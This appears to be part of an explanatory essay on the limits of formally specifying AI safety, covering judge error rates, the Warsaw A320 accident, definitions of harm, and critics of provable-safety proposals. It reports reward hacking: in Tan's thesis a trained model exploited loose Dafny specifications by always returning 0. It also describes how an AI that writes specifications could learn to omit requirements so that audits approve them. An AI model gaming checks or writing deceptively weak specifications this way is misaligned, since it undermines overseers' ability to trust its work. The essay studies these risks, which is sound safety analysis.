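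Judges of mathematical statements make mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) reports that a language model made errors about 14% of the time when judging whether a formal statement matched its English original. Human-written statements are also an imperfect standard for comparison, since *ReForm* found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, two widely used collections.

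A judge that knows what a statement is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. To avoid this, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) also used an AI translator that saw only the Lean statement and put it into English. A judge then checked whether the translation and the textbook version each implied the other. The judge was told to watch for extra conditions, which make a theorem weaker. The one-gigabyte limit on the compression theorem is such a condition.

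### How many cases would someone have to judge?

These tools can compare a specification only with a substitute for what somebody wants, such as a list of examples, a program, another specification or an AI's reading of the request. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) divides the work for Lean in a similar way. Lean can check that a statement is well formed, and another tool can sometimes prove two statements equivalent, but a human or AI judge has to decide whether a statement matches the English.

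What the tools can do is replace one hard judgement with many easier ones. Whether this is enough for approval depends on which cases people get to judge. Suppose a specification is wrong about a fraction *p* of the cases that occur in practice, and someone judges *k* random cases without making a mistake. They will miss the fault with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

If a specification is wrong about one case in a thousand, a person must judge about 3,000 randomly chosen cases to reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%. At ten seconds each, that is roughly a day's work. A fault that affects one case in a million requires about three million judgements, or four years of working days. Even a fault this rare may be unacceptable if an attacker can choose the input.

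A tool that chooses the cases can do far better, because one question about a rare case is enough to tell apart a candidate specification that gets it right and one that gets it wrong. Critics and mutation tools can also direct people to unusual cases. But when they stop finding faults, nobody knows whether the specification is right or the tools have missed something.

For some questions, a machine can make sure that people see everything relevant, as Amazon's access findings are meant to do. To approve a whole specification this way, someone would have to divide all possible cases into groups and judge an example from each. A machine can often prove that the specification treats every case in a group alike, but not that people want the same thing in all of them. For the charity's address list, "two entries with the same name and address" looks like a single group. If the example shows one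 person who signed up twice, the charity will approve merging such entries, and the son will stop getting letters.

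## Specifications of harm, and specifications written by an AI nobody trusts

The charity can put the son back on its list once somebody notices. The harm from an error in a specification meant to prevent injury is harder to undo. Such a specification is also harder to judge, because it refers to effects in the world. Whoever approves it must also approve the world model that predicts those effects.

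### The wet runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) and thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust) help an aircraft stop. Both are dangerous in flight, so the A320's software kept them locked until its sensors indicated a landing.

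The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. Let $C_L$ and $C_R$ mean that the aircraft's weight has compressed the left and right main shock absorbers, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each. Let $w_L$ and $w_R$ be the speeds of the left and right wheels in knots. Once the crew had selected them, the devices unlocked under these conditions:

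$$\text{spoilers: }(C_L\wedge C_R)\vee(w_L>72\wedge w_R>72),\qquad \text{reversers: }C_L\wedge C_R.$$

Air traffic control had warned of sudden changes in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway, but the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left shock absorber didn't compress until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The software kept the spoilers and reversers locked until then, and the crew couldn't override it. The wheel brakes, which had their own condition, took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and a pilot and a passenger died.

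At the average deceleration it later achieved, the aircraft would have needed about 1,830 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, and it had 2,030 metres left. This estimate is rough because braking would have been less effective at that speed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw blamed the crew's decisions, because the tailwind was well over the limit and they could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes.

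The investigators judged the aircraft serviceable, although worn tread on three of its tyres may have helped it slide on the wet runway. The software did what its rules required. A proof of that would have been correct, and the accident would still have happened. The rule for the reversers depends on an assumption about the world:

$$\text{the aircraft is on the ground}\iff C_L\wedge C_R.$$

The formula was false for nine seconds. A reader could easily approve it, because an aircraft that has landed normally does rest on both sets of wheels. To see the problem, they would have to think of a fast, banked landing in a crosswind, and the formula doesn't mention speed or wind.

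If the rule required only one compressed shock absorber, the reversers could unlock during a bounce. The investigators instead recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override, which would let the crew overrule the software.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people must be able to trust the world model, and rank ways of building one by how much safety they would provide. In one of the stronger approaches, human experts audit the whole model, which AI may have helped to write. A still stronger one uses models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model should instead list everything a person might do, and that the proof should cover every possibility.

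### "Never cause harm to a person"

A specification against harm also fits on one line. For every action *a* that an AI takes and every person *p*,

$$\neg\,\mathrm{Harms}(a,p).$$

The difficulty is in defining "harms". An injection hurts but may prevent a disease. A tutor who tells a student that an essay is poor may upset them but also help them. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about disputed edge cases like these.

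Even clear cases can depend on facts the AI doesn't have. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Advice to take a common painkiller is fine for most people but dangerous for some patients with kidney disease. They also consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

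A definition also has to say what counts as causing harm. One natural idea is to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. If $W_p(a)$ measures how well person *p* fares when the AI does *a*, and $a_0$ is some default action, then

$$\mathrm{Harms}(a,p)\iff W_p(a)<W_p(a_0).$$

Suppose a robot in a care home fails to bring a resident's insulin. If the default $a_0$ is that the robot does nothing, the robot has harmed nobody, because the resident is no worse off than with an idle robot. If the default is what a competent nurse would do, the robot has harmed the resident. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't check what $a_0$ is won't know whether the specification covers neglect.

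Comparisons of this kind also fail when there are several causes and each is enough to produce the harm. If two robots park across the same fire exit and either one would have blocked it, people would still have been trapped if only one of them had been there, so under the formula neither robot harmed anyone.

The specification also needs a time limit on the effects it counts. A limit of one day would permit a treatment that causes cancer ten years later. Having no limit would probably forbid almost everything, since even changing a bus timetable will eventually put somebody in the path of an accident.

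For most machines, "never" is too strict, and a realistic specification would limit the probability of harm instead. Such limits can be hard to judge too. A one-in-a-million daily chance of injuring somebody sounds very safe for one robot, but a million such robots could injure 365 people a year within that limit.

A care home might count falls instead of defining harm. When staff try to reduce falls by fitting handrails and better lighting, fewer falls usually mean safer residents. But a capable AI told to minimise falls could keep all the residents in bed, where they wouldn't fall but would lose their strength and freedom. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to fail once they become targets.

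People could also let an AI learn the specification from examples of what they prefer. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different sets of preferences. The learned specification is also usually a neural network that nobody can read, so people can't audit it.

### Asking for less

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several ways to make the problem smaller. The simplest is to limit what the system does. A machine that makes DNA might be barred from making the DNA of certain known pathogens, or a chip might have to stop working outside a permitted area. These requirements resemble the narrow, reusable properties that people can already judge fairly well.

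Another answer is a conservative condition, one that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose a robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and can stop within half a second, and people nearby move at up to 2 metres per second. The gap between them can shrink by at most

$$(1+2)\times 0.5=1.5\text{ metres}$$

while the robot brakes. If it always brakes when somebody comes within 1.5 metres, it will have stopped before they can touch. Nobody has to define harm or predict where people will walk. But a robot with this rule can't help a resident out of bed, which may be the reason the care home bought it.

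A condition can also be conservative about one danger and increase another. At Warsaw, requiring both shock absorbers to be compressed was a cautious way to keep the reversers from opening in flight, but it also delayed their opening on the ground.

A whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, so a car's image recognition has no complete specification. People can still require that the car keep its distance from pedestrians. Proving that it does requires a world model that includes how often the cameras miss a pedestrian, and somebody has to judge whether that number is right.

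The last answer is to use several specifications at once. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, with a smaller set of core rules for situations the designers didn't expect. Several specifications help if they omit different things. If every author forgot that residents can lose their strength in bed, requiring the AI to satisfy all the specifications won't protect residents from that harm.

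### An author that searches for gaps

Even an honest author can accidentally write a specification that permits a harmful plan. An ordinary programmer may never come across that plan, but a system that searches hard for the highest score is much more likely to find it.

Suppose one in a thousand of the plans that a specification permits is harmful, and that harmful plans score higher than the rest. A system that takes a permitted plan at random picks a harmful one 0.1% of the time. A system that compares 10,000 random plans and keeps the best picks a harmful one with probability

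$$1-(1-0.001)^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%.$$

The same problem affects world models. The earlier estimate that a guarantee survives *n* steps with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ assumes that the model is wrong at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Engineers may have measured $\varepsilon$ in ordinary use, but an optimiser may steer towards unusual situations because the model wrongly predicts good results there. The limit on errors therefore has to hold in whatever situations the AI chooses.

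*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis supervised by Tegmark, reports a harmless version of this search. Tan trained a small open language model to write Dafny programs that met given specifications. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a reward. A program earned full credit if Dafny verified it and partial credit if it only compiled.

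The average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Tan looked at the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that the model had learned to exploit their specifications. One task was a puzzle about packing cowbells into boxes, but its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program always returned 0, and Dafny accepted it.

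In another task, the specification already contained a function that calculated the remaining area of a farm, and the model's program just called it. The program gives the right answer, so the fault lay more in the training task than in the specification. Because Tan examined only five tasks, the thesis doesn't show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts.

Tan then had Claude rate the tasks in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334, removing those with unfaithful specifications, those that gave away too much of the answer, and those that were too easy. A larger model, allowed four attempts with Dafny's error messages, solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks before training and 31.1% afterwards. The training also penalised any attempt to change the specification or to make Dafny assume something false. A program can detect that kind of cheating by inspecting the text, but Tan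 needed an AI's judgement to filter the tasks because a program can't reliably detect that "not negative" is a poor description of packing cowbells.

The specifications in this experiment were fixed, and the model wrote only the programs. An AI would have more influence at level 5 on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, where it writes the parts of a specification and people audit them. If its training rewards it when people approve a specification and a proof succeeds, even an AI that intends no harm may learn to write specifications that look right and are easy to prove. Leaving out a requirement helps with both, since it makes the text shorter and the proof easier.

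Error rates from experiments with honest material can therefore make an audit look safer than it is. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment accepted 51% of the incorrect postconditions. If an AI could submit five different faulty specifications to such reviewers, and their verdicts were independent, at least one would pass with probability

$$1-0.49^5\approx 97\%.$$

An AI that learned which faults reviewers miss would need fewer attempts.

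There is a partial defence. People can write a short requirement $S_H$ in advance, let the AI write the detailed specification $S_A$, and demand a proof that

$$\forall b\;\bigl(S_A(b)\Rightarrow S_H(b)\bigr).$$

The system will then still satisfy $S_H$, whatever gaps the AI leaves in $S_A$. This makes it much safer to accept details from an untrusted author, but only for the requirements people thought of themselves. For other requirements, people depend on their own audit and on AI critics, which may have learned the same blind spots.

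### Critics of provable safety

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will soon have world models good enough for the threats people worry about most. Engineers used formal verification to check for internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

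Dickson's main example is a machine that provably never makes harmful DNA. Dickson argues that somebody would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly what a new virus would do. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

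Dalrymple and colleagues propose both a narrow rule and a broad one. One passage mentions machines that can't make certain pathogens, and a later example calls for rejecting any sequence that could be used to make substances harmful to human health. A commenter objects that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the narrow rule, which the commenter treats as the whole proposal. People can check the narrow rule against a list. Dickson's objection is serious for the broad rule, because a sequence may be dangerous without resembling anything on the list.

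Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. A proof doesn't always require a simulation either. Omohundro's example is a weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. Without friction, its energy *E* never changes:

$$E=\tfrac12mv^2+\tfrac12kx^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |x|\le\sqrt{2E/k}.$$

This limits how far the weight can ever move from its resting point, without anyone calculating where it will be at a particular time.

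This answer works well for machines that people design, but less well for everything those machines affect. Another participant asked how anyone could specify that a program won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Programmers can design their own program so that its properties can be proved, but the specification would also have to describe every way other people's systems can fail. Omohundro said the aim was to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from specified kinds of attacker. That is more achievable than a general promise not to cause harm. He also agreed that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

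Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for property-based testing, likes formal verification but thinks that a world model and a safety specification only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing the dangers and asking directly whether each one is real. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. An informal list of dangers can also have omissions. A formal model lets a machine work out the consequences of its assumptions, but it takes much more work to write, and readers may trust it more than they should.

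Safeguarded AI, which Ammann leads and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds, was meant to put the idea into practice. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and hoped for safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, announced in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme would broaden its tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs instead of investing in specialised AI systems.

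Under Ammann, the programme has also turned its practical work towards cybersecurity. The stated reason is the speed of AI progress, not any failure to specify harm. Still, the change moves the programme towards systems that people design themselves, where Omohundro's reply is strongest. Helping people judge specifications better remains a goal for 2027, so the programme hasn't yet settled the dispute with its critics.

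### Who may approve a specification for everyone

The charity could decide for itself what to do about two people with the same name. But a specification of acceptable harm applies to people who never asked for the system and who don't all want the same thing. If two people disagree about even one behaviour, no specification can match both their intents. The judge then needs the authority to choose between those intents as well as the skill to read the formula.

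Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally through "collective deliberation", but they don't describe how this would work. Governments haven't settled the matter either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in dealing with the risks of AI, and the first is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

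Voting on each clause wouldn't necessarily produce a usable specification. Suppose three relatives of care home residents vote on two rules for a robot and on one claim about the world:

| | It must never restrain a resident | It must prevent every fall it can | Only restraint can prevent some falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

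Each relative has a consistent view, but no robot can follow both rules if the majority is right about the world. A solver could find the contradiction immediately, but it couldn't determine which rule the relatives should give up. Part of their disagreement is also about the world model.

Experts could settle whether restraint is ever the only way to prevent a fall, but they have no special authority to decide how many falls are acceptable in exchange for letting residents walk around. The residents and their families have a better claim to decide that, but most of them can't read a formal specification. They would have to rely on experts to choose which cases to show them, and that choice can influence what they decide.

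Approval doesn't have to be permanent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. They propose this to make the guarantee more reliable, but people could also use each renewal to change the specification. A care home could revise its rules every few months as residents and relatives saw the effects. Renewal is much less useful when a single mistake could do irreversible harm.
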